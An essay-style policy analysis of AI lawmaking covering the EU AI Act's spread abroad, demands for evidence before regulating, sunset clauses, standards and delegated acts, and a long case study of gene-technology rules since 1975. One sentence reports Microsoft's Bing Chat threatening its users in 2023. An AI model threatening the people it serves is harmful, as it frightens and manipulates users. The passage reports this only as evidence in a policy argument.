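The Commission's draft required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large dataset. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind objected. The draft's explanatory text was worded more softly, and in early 2022 the French presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed requiring this only to the best extent possible. Negotiators can therefore catch a flaw before a law passes. But if drafts influence other governments, as Siegmann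 and Anderljung think they do, another country could copy the mistake before anyone corrects it.

Siegmann and Anderljung accept the objection, but argue that if the EU's rules are likely to spread, people everywhere have a stake in getting them right, and the rules should be able to adapt as AI grows more powerful. They also distinguish between governments that copy the EU before anyone knows the results and governments that learn from the results first. The second group is less likely to copy bad rules, but only because it waits to see how they work.

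Countries also copy laws selectively, which limits both the damage and the benefit. China's 2021 privacy law protects citizens against companies much as the GDPR does, but gives them no protection against the state. A government can also copy a law's text without having the courts and habits that give it effect. More than a dozen countries adopted rules based on the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, yet the directive led to few significant lawsuits even in the EU.

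The influence argument therefore depends on the first mover writing a better rule than others would have written for themselves. Many Europeans believe this about the EU. Bradford observes that foreign companies often would have preferred a different rule, and that foreign governments are seldom enthusiastic about EU standards overriding their own.

Some governments now openly resist EU digital rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how officials in Washington came to see Brussels as a hostile regulator of American firms. CEPA, a policy institute, reported in *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further changes in EU digital rules. Bradford gave such resistance little weight in her theory because she thought other governments could do little to counter EU rules.

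*Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), from the legal scholar's newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, argues that the AI Act has had less influence than the Commission expected, partly because other governments offer rival models, some of them stricter. But the Act has also helped lawmakers abroad who never meant to copy it. When opponents claimed that regulation was impossible, these lawmakers could point out that companies already accepted detailed rules in Europe. The newsletter argues that the Digital Omnibus weakens this reply most of all, because opponents can now say that Europe tried strict rules and regretted it. Retreating from early legislation may therefore harm the case for regulation more than never legislating.

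### Why proof can come too late

The argument from protection holds even if no other country follows, but it depends on having a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Many people in AI policy reject acting that early. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for rules "rooted in science and fact". Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, argued the same year that legislators should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before committing heavily to a policy against it.

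*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will overlook certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they know more about openly offensive outputs than about subtle prejudice. And a record of success is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth, and the earlier successes made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

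Casper and colleagues also think industries exploit calls for more evidence. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues note that Bommasani's article did not list five co-authors' ties to AI companies.

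Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. The alarm about tobacco proved right, but the alarms about comic books and lifts that Dickinson cites did not, and a legislator in 1965 or 2026 cannot tell in advance which alarms are justified. The history shows only that a demand for proof can be a tactic.

#### Rules that gather evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, much as a ban on a food ingredient limits what a manufacturer may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, much as a manufacturer may be required to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules early, because rules that produce information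 are most valuable when little is known.

They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute. By this count the EU, which legislated early, was also doing the most to find out whether its rules were right, although many of the Act's duties had not yet begun.

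Besides informing officials, a legal duty to record risks gives developers a reason to address them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff can use the document in court. Under such a duty, staying silent is no longer the safe choice, and a developer that records a danger and ignores it leaves evidence of carelessness.

Casper and colleagues accept that computation is a poor guide to danger. But if crossing a compute threshold only means registering a model, then setting the threshold at the wrong level makes some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. Casper and colleagues call that risk "practically negligible".

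However, the environmental impact statements that Dickinson and Frazier criticise are process rules too, and a duty to document can grow expensive. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do most of what the list requires, and that if disclosure later leads to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. The second answer is stronger, because the first covers only companies that made such promises and doesn't address how the paperwork might expand.

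The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard to policies that commit a government heavily. They also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether to make such measures compulsory now, and how much evidence should justify limits on what developers may build.

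#### From disclosure to limits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the Collingridge dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) and agreed with part of the case for waiting. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including those in California and New York.

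Amodei now thinks the danger has become clear enough for binding rules, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that leading models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He expects biological risks and failures of control to follow. In November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for an American law. Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

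1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a leading model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even training, that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
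4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Legislators might, for example, require a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Most of these go well beyond process regulation. A power to block training limits what a company may build, so by Casper and colleagues' distinction it needs stronger evidence than a reporting duty does. Amodei has evidence of cyber risk, but the speed limit is based on a forecast about self-improvement. He argues that voluntary caution cannot protect the public because one company's defection is enough to put people at risk. This is a reason for a rule to bind every company, but it doesn't establish how strict the rule should be. Amodei also runs a company that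 the law would bind, so his proposal is open to the charge of regulatory capture.

A government that waits to legislate may face delays in building expertise as well as in making rules. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that the capacity to govern takes so long to build that a government waiting for certainty may have no time left to prepare. A government needs testers and inspectors before it can use a power to block a model. Doing nothing can also settle matters by default, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) illustrates with the early internet. These arguments support starting to build agencies now more strongly than setting detailed limits now.

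When a harm can cross borders, protecting people at home again depends partly on influence abroad. An American law would not stop a developer in another country from building a dangerous system. Amodei would combine regulation at home with export controls that keep advanced chips from China, blocks on its remote use of data centres, and better protection for trade secrets. His approach relies on the United States keeping its lead, whereas Bradford would rely on a large market to spread the rule abroad. If the lead shrank, a strict law would bind only some of the companies able to cause the harm, and a rule that other governments were willing to adopt would matter more than an early one.

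## The case that a law's form matters more than its date

An early mistake does lasting damage only if nobody can correct it. Some writers therefore worry less about when a government legislates than about how it writes the law. They would legislate once there is a good reason to, and include ways to change the law later. This approach follows Collingridge's advice about technology, which was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Legislators have used some of these methods for decades, so there is a record to check.

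### Legislating as an experiment

Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, and Jonathan Zeitlin, of the University of Amsterdam, call their version of this idea experimentalist governance. Their *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011) describes a cycle that begins when central and local bodies agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies pursue those goals by their own methods, report the results and compare them with what others achieved. Everyone then revises the goals and methods, and the cycle repeats. This approach suits problems for which officials cannot settle precise goals and methods in advance.

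*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) applies the theory to the EU's AI Act. Crum finds few concrete rules in the Act, chiefly the bans, a register of systems, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Most other provisions require companies to set up procedures, document their choices and justify them. National authorities supervise high-risk systems, the subject of 44 of the Act's 113 articles, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum thinks one of these two systems of supervision may eventually dominate, and some provisions may never take effect in practice. He compares the Act to a "laboratory of collective learning".

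Crum's main prediction is that other governments will borrow parts of the Act and the EU will borrow from them in turn, rather than everyone copying the EU. He doesn't offer advice on drafting, and he acknowledges that legislators may not have planned the double system, since they added the part on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. But his analysis reveals a drawback of keeping a law open to revision. A foreign legislature can copy a ban much more easily than a set of procedures whose content depends on guidance that officials have yet to write.

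### Forcing a second look

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas opponents would normally need one to repeal it. As a result, a deadlocked legislature can no longer preserve a bad rule by doing nothing, but it would also lose a good one.

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reported that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired, although scholars have often assumed that legislatures renew such laws routinely. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. But his findings also challenged the link between temporary laws and experimentalist governance, since a law can lapse without anyone having learned from it.

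Jones and Quandt (2025) compared US state sunset laws from 1963 to 2022. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, they found that the clauses worked best when a lapse was a real possibility and legislators had to actively choose renewal. Without the threat of a lapse, the dates became "symbolic deadlines". Reviews of whole agencies brought the most consistent benefits. In Texas, a commission conducts these reviews. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), each agency evaluates itself, the commission's staff analyse its performance, costs and necessity, and the commission then holds public hearings.

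However, *New Research*, a summary from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, describes the promise of sunset laws as leaner, more efficient government. Lower costs do not show that legislators corrected a mistaken safety rule, because dropping a useful rule could also lower costs.

A review clause is milder because it requires officials to evaluate a law by a certain date but leaves the law in force whatever they find. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* examined four Commission departments between 2013 and 2016. Of 34 laws adopted in the later part of that period, 32 contained a review clause. But 69 of 85 reviews came late, by just over a year on average, and the Commission rarely explained the delay. Within six months of publication, the European Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27. Both institutions may have used other reports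 later, but the auditors considered this a missed chance to guide the Commission's next steps.

Those figures are about ten years old, but Parliament still has complaints about oversight. In the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*, members regretted that the Commission had published no annual report for 2024 on the application of EU law. The Commission had followed the practice of annual reporting since 1983 but had moved to a different reporting cycle.

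For AI, even a review done on time may come too late. Commission guidelines recommend at least three full years of data before an evaluation. With the usual delay, the wait is about four years, which is as long as ChatGPT has been available to the public.

### Letting others fill in the details

Legislators can also let another body update a law. Under EU law, the Parliament and the Council may allow the Commission to amend non-essential parts of a statute through delegated acts, though either legislator can block a change. The Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold this way, for example.

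The Digital Omnibus on AI expanded the role of delegated acts. Legislators thought the AI Act might overlap with the EU's machinery regulation, so they removed AI in machinery from the full high-risk regime. They then required the Commission to add the corresponding duties to the machinery rules by delegated act, according to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. This avoids another full round of legislation, but how well it protects people now depends on what the Commission writes.

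Technical standards are another way to delegate. A statute sets the duty, such as managing risk properly, and specialists write down how to meet it. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that laws should define what counts as acceptable AI behaviour while standards specify how companies demonstrate it. They want standards in numbered versions, like software, so that specialists can update them without amending the law. Their model is the GDPR, which companies put into practice partly through ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI model may give different outputs under untested conditions.

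The EU's experience shows how long this can take:

- **May 2023:** CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, accepted the Commission's request for AI standards. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the deadline was April 2025.
- **Spring 2025:** The Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the high-risk duties were then due to begin.
- **October 2025:** The standards bodies allowed some drafts to skip the final formal vote if national consultations went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "exceptional and temporary", and said that comments from the consultation would go into the next version.
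- **July 2026:** The first standard supporting the Act appeared. It covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the suite will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

The first standard therefore took more than three years from the request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, officials must still check that a standard reflects the Act and then list it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. Standards also take time in other fields. The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products, in October 2024, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November 2026.

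Delegating the detail thus spared legislators from writing it, but the Act's timetable came to depend on committees that they did not control.

### Rules that wait for a condition

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes such rules across AI policy. Supplementary unemployment benefits would begin if AI caused job losses to mount, and workers would get better sick leave if employment grew instead. Other rules would work on a sliding scale, with safety duties becoming stricter as models grew more capable. Legislators would decide in advance how to respond to each outcome, without having to predict which one will occur.

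AI developers have made similar promises, known as if-then commitments. A company might promise that if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would prevent consumers from easily getting that help. Skladany thinks these promises are insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies decide what is safe enough.

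The main practical difficulty is deciding who determines whether the condition has been met. The Commission faced this when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the high-risk duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission decided that adequate support for compliance existed, or on fixed backstop dates if it made no such decision.

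CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that businesses would face "a moving target", because the Commission could trigger the rules earlier than they expected. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that a joint committee of the European Parliament voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for fixed dates instead. The final law kept the backstop dates and dropped the trigger.

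This trigger was poor because it depended on an official judgement that companies could not predict. A trigger tied to a published statistic would be easier to anticipate, although people could dispute the statistic. The backstop was the better part of the design, because without one, a rule that depends on somebody's decision may never take effect. British ministers often decide when parts of an Act take effect, and many sections never have, according to a paper from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022). Parliament passed an Act in 1928 to fix the date of Easter, and no minister has ever brought it into force.

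### Wording that names no technology

Legislators can reduce the need for amendments by describing a harm or an act rather than a device. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the American ban on deceptive commercial practices both use such technology-neutral wording.

This shifts the job of adapting the law from legislators to courts, which can be slow. American judges took decades to settle what the 1986 hacking law covered.

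Regulating AI by use instead of by technique also has limits. The AI Act's high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education and border control, and Crum notes that the area stands in for the harm. That works for a finished product with a known purpose, but not for a general-purpose model, which can have thousands of uses.

### Laws that produce evidence

A sunset or review date is of little use if officials have no information when it arrives. The EU's auditors found that 29 of 102 laws had no clause on monitoring by the member states, and that two thirds of 80 completed reviews acknowledged gaps in their data. These findings strengthen Casper and colleagues' case for early duties to register models and report incidents. Such duties can supply the information needed to correct a law later, and reports can arrive well before a formal evaluation.

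Someone must also act on the information. In November 2013 a Commission review acknowledged that official emissions tests might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more than the limits allowed. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law without taking this into account. In September 2015 the "Dieselgate" scandal broke out over cars that polluted far more on the road than in tests. The auditors present the case as a failure to use an existing review. A law that requires AI incident reports could also require an official to answer them publicly by a certain date, so that ignoring a warning would at least be visible.

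### One duty written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, before they release a model. It could write the duty in three ways:

1. **Fixed number:** Any developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must test it before release.
2. **Adjustable number:** Any developer that uses more operations than the agency specifies must test the model before release. The agency starts at 10²⁵ and may change the figure.
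3. **General standard:** Every developer must take reasonable care to find and reduce dangerous capabilities before release.

| | Fixed number | Adjustable number | General standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty for firms | High: a developer can estimate the operations before training | High now, lower over several years | Low until regulators or courts explain what care requires |
| Ease of correction | Needs a new vote | Needs an agency procedure, which can be slow if companies fight it | Often needs no amendment, but a bad court ruling may need a higher court or a new law |
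| Ease of copying | Easy, but later corrections do not reach the copy | Harder: the other country needs a capable agency | Easy to copy the words, hard to copy the courts that give them meaning |

Suppose that better training methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous capability by a factor of ten. Training a model with that capability once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and now takes 2 × 10²⁴, well below the original threshold. If the threshold is fixed in law, the developer need not test the model unless the legislature lowers it. An agency with the power to adjust the threshold could lower it to 10²⁴, which would bring the model back under the rule, along with many harmless models of similar size.

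The general standard requires the developer to take care throughout, but it has to guess which tests a court would consider adequate. So a cautious company may pay for too many tests, and a reckless one may run too few.

Legislators can combine these forms. For high-risk systems, the EU sets broad requirements in the Act, and companies can show compliance by following detailed standards. This gives companies a predictable route, provided the standards arrive on time.

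The comparison also suggests that a law will rarely be both easy to correct and highly influential, because the version that is easiest to copy can be corrected only by a new vote.

### The price of flexibility

Companies object first to uncertainty, because a developer may spend years building a product and wants to know which rules will apply when it is ready. Skladany answers that a law announcing its future steps gives companies more certainty than having no law and waiting to see what politicians do. That depends on whether the steps are measurable, and the Commission's trigger was weak on this point. Supporters of flexible law can also say that fixed rules are less secure than they look. The EU originally fixed a date for many high-risk duties, but legislators moved it only days before it arrived, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from the firm date.

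Flexible rules are also easier to weaken without much public attention, because parliaments vote in public while few people follow technical committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that people representing corporate interests made up 56% of the experts working on AI in national standards bodies in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025). These shares alone do not prove that companies skewed the standards, since companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

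Outsiders have little means of checking, however. The Commission acknowledged in a case before the European Ombudsman that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with the participants. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

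Publishing minutes would help, and a statute can also limit which changes officials may make on their own. For example, it could let an agency lower the threshold above which models need testing, but require a vote to raise it. This protects against officials quietly weakening the rule, though it also makes an excessive rule harder to relax.

Even an open vote does not ensure that legislators fix the right thing. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Digital Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and bought time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. On that view, an easily moved date lets politicians avoid the harder argument about content. Defenders of the Act would answer that legislators postponed the duties because companies lacked the standards to meet them, not because the duties were wrong.

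Finally, flexible rules need expert staff to judge whether a threshold still makes sense, read the incident reports and check the standards. The Ombudsman asked whether the Commission had the in-house expertise to review the standards it had ordered. Supporters of flexible rules can reply that a fixed rule needs expertise too, because somebody has to choose the right number at the start, when people know least about the technology, while an agency with a flexible rule can learn as it goes.

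But that reply works only if the government can hire and keep such people. A small country with few AI specialists may do better with a simple rule it can enforce and a sunset clause that makes its parliament reconsider the rule.

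## Are flawed early rules repaired? Gene technology since 1975

Several governments wrote rules for gene technology out of similar fears, but some changed their rules much sooner than others. American health officials began loosening their laboratory rules within three years. The American rule for engineered crops still rests on a test from 1987, despite more than two decades of attempts to replace it. The European Union agreed in 2026 to loosen its crop rules, but the change does not apply until 2028.

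Recombinant DNA is a method of cutting genes out of one organism and joining them to the DNA of another, usually a bacterium, which copies the new genes each time it divides. Scientists mostly used *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The fear was that an altered strain would escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, or genes from a cancer virus, among people.

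### A rule that its makers expected to change

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. The signatories admitted they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

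About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed to resume most of the work behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, and to hold off on some experiments for the time being. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they wanted the strictest precautions at the start and expected to adjust them as knowledge grew, accepting that many of the dangers might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected. They set out their assumptions about the risks and acknowledged that these were guesses, much as Collingridge would recommend five years later.

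The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on Asilomar in June 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes two sets of precautions:

- **Physical containment** had four levels. The lowest, P1, matched an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.
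- **Biological containment** had three levels, which depended on how unlikely the host bacteria were to survive outside the laboratory.

The guidelines set a level of each kind for every type of experiment and banned some outright. They bound only researchers with NIH money, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

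### Thirty months frozen, then a change every three months

Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he concluded that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to become an epidemic germ. A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached the same view in June 1977. This mattered a great deal because about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12.

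Even so, the guidelines stayed "practically frozen", in Fredrickson's words, for two and a half years. NIH had promised frequent revision but had not written down a procedure for it. Officials had to complete an environmental impact statement, fight two lawsuits, hold public hearings and satisfy the staff of the cabinet secretary above them. The revised guidelines, which took effect on 2 January 1979, lowered most of the required precautions and exempted the experiments that looked least risky.

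NIH also added the missing procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could now propose a change, and NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of its advisory committee. The committee voted, and an NIH official made the decision. According to Talbot, NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. It relaxed the requirements for K-12 in January 1980 and exempted research with that strain in July 1981.

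The comparison is useful because the procedure changed while the agency, the rules and the research stayed the same. It is imperfect because evidence was also accumulating and public alarm was fading. Still, NIH had an expert consensus about K-12 in 1977 and took eighteen more months to act on any of it.

To guard against scientists relaxing the rules simply for their own convenience, NIH had enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, ethics or public attitudes. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going much further and making the guidelines a voluntary code. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, Johnson reports. By 1983 scientists had made millions of altered clones in thousands of laboratories,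 and nobody had shown an actual hazard.

Congress came close to taking control of the rules away from NIH. Members introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, one of which would have halted the research until a risk assessment was complete. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Fredrickson believed that rigid administrative procedures would have made it harder to keep up with new findings. He was defending his own agency's freedom, but the later history of American crop rules supports his view.

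### Old statutes and a new trigger

In 1986 the White House's science office published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture dealt with risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency with pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration with food. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to judge a product by its characteristics and risks, not by the process that made it. People who now prefer existing law to new AI statutes recommend a similar arrangement.

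The Agriculture Department soon departed from that principle because it had to use a statute on plant pests. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) required developers to get authorisation for an engineered plant if they had used a plant pest to make it. The rule covered most engineered plants of the time, because the usual technique inserted genes with material from a plant pest. In effect, whether the agency reviewed a plant depended on how it was made.

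The test has since become both too wide and too narrow. A harmless plant made in the old way stays regulated until its developer files data and wins an exemption. But a developer who edits a plant's genes without using pest material may escape regulation altogether. The agency said in 2017 that checking only for plant-pest risk was "not sufficient" to identify all the risks.

By then it had been trying to rewrite the rule for thirteen years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts the attempts:

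- **2004:** APHIS announced that it would reconsider the rules, including whether to assess engineered plants as possible weeds.
- **2008:** It published a proposal and received more than 88,000 comments. It withdrew the proposal in 2015.
- **2017:** It published a second proposal, which drew only 203 comments, and withdrew it within ten months. Commenters had worried that it would hinder innovation and create two inconsistent systems.
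- **2020:** It adopted a rule, proposed the year before, that looked at a plant's new trait and exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced.
- **2024:** Groups representing farmers, consumers and environmentalists had sued, and on 2 December the court struck the rule down.

The court held that APHIS had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. Its order restored the regulations that the 2020 rule had replaced. Reviews under the 2020 rule had taken about 41 days on average. Critics such as the Center for Science in the Public Interest had objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape oversight under that rule.

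In May 2026 the department itself acknowledged that the revived rules "do not take clear notice of substantial advances in biotechnology since the late 1980s" and asked the public for alternatives (USDA, *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act*, 2026). A planned interim rule had not appeared by March 2026. In November the agency was inviting comments on an engineered corn through the old petition process (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

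This is lock-in by the strict test, because APHIS knew of the flaw, tried to remove it and failed. It also fits the narrower form of the ossification thesis, which concerns contested rules with high stakes. The court is responsible only for the delay since 2024. APHIS itself caused the delay in the sixteen years before 2020, partly by withdrawing its own proposals. Smaller repairs went through much more easily. APHIS amended the 1987 rules six times between 1988 and 2005, adding exemptions and a quicker notification route, but none of the amendments replaced the plant-pest test.

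### Europe writes the technique into law

The European Union passed a new law instead of relying on existing statutes. *Directive 1990/220* (1990) required approval before anyone released or sold a genetically modified organism (GMO). It defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material had changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination", and attached lists of techniques. A plant's legal status therefore depended on how it was made, whatever its properties.

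For some years the law worked well enough for companies. The EU approved 18 products between October 1991 and October 1998, according to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005), and France was the strongest supporter of the technology as late as 1998. Approvals then stopped under the same directive, as the governments applying it changed their minds. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would suspend new authorisations until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology.

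Legislators were already revising the old law. The Commission had proposed amendments in February 1998, and the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the law in October 2002. The new directive kept almost the same definition, adding only that human beings do not count as GMOs. Approvals still did not resume. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, said that month that the legal framework was in place but that opposed governments would "try to move the goal posts". The quotation comes from USTR, the American trade office, which was preparing a case against the EU. Her prediction fits what followed, since Denmark asked in December for a law on environmental liability as well.

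The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that on 19 May 2004 the Commission approved a pest-resistant sweetcorn, the first approval since 1998, after national governments had failed to agree. A WTO panel later found that the EU had operated a general moratorium in practice.

The six-year standstill is therefore weak evidence about whether early rules resist change. Legislators rewrote the 1990 law in about three years, and the standstill continued. They were also responding to complaints that the rules were too lax, whereas critics of the American rules mostly found them too strict.

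#### The ruling of 2018 and the reform of 2026

The definition became a problem when plant breeders took up gene editing, especially CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012. Editing can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding DNA from another species. The 2001 directive exempted mutagenesis, the older practice of exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis methods that had appeared or mostly been developed since 2001. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full GMO approval, even though plants with many random changes from radiation were exempt.

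The EU's governments asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in April 2021 that the GMO laws were not fit for regulating certain gene-edited plants. One difficulty was that laboratory tests sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from a natural mutant, so an inspector might be unable to show that a grower had broken the law. The Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025.

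The EU adopted the reform on 17 June 2026 as Regulation 2026/1388. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission confirms that edited plants stay under the old GMO rules until then. The Commission must also adopt delegated and implementing acts before the system can run, and it collected evidence for these in September 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sorts plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them like ordinary plants once authorities have checked that they qualify. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GMO rules. Plants bred to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1.

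This is only a partial repair. It leaves out animals, fungi and microorganisms, because legislators considered the evidence on them more limited. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law, and legislators wrote that they saw no indication that its requirements for such plants needed adapting. Many crop scientists would dispute that, but the EU has not acknowledged a flaw there, so keeping those rules is a disputed policy rather than a clear case of lock-in. The new law also caps the number and size of changes allowed in a category 1 plant. Those caps reflect today's knowledge and may become outdated, as the lists of techniques did.

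### Copies of the European model

EU-style rules spread widely, chiefly through the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty agreed in January 2000 that took effect in 2003. An exporter must obtain the importing country's informed consent before first shipping a living modified organism for release into the environment. This duty applies to organisms made with "modern biotechnology", and the importing country may refuse when scientific evidence is incomplete. More than 170 parties have joined, but the United States has not. International funding helped more than a hundred countries draft biosafety frameworks, many of them for the first time.

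The EU shares the credit with African and other developing countries. They often pressed harder than the EU for a strict treaty in the negotiations because they feared becoming testing grounds for products that others would not accept. They had European law as a model and the EU as an ally.

Copies of the EU's rules were easier to repair than the original. The protocol covers only organisms with a "novel combination of genetic material", and regulators in several countries took this to exclude gene-edited plants with no foreign DNA. Brazil set up a procedure for confirming that a plant is excluded in 2018, followed by Japan in 2019, Nigeria in 2020 and Kenya in 2022, all of them parties to the treaty. Argentina, which signed the treaty but never ratified it, had set up the first such procedure in 2015. Each country acted through guidance or regulations, years before the EU passed its reform.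 A copy of an early law can therefore be repaired sooner than the original if its wording is looser and fewer people can block a change.

### A limit on embryos that nobody had reached

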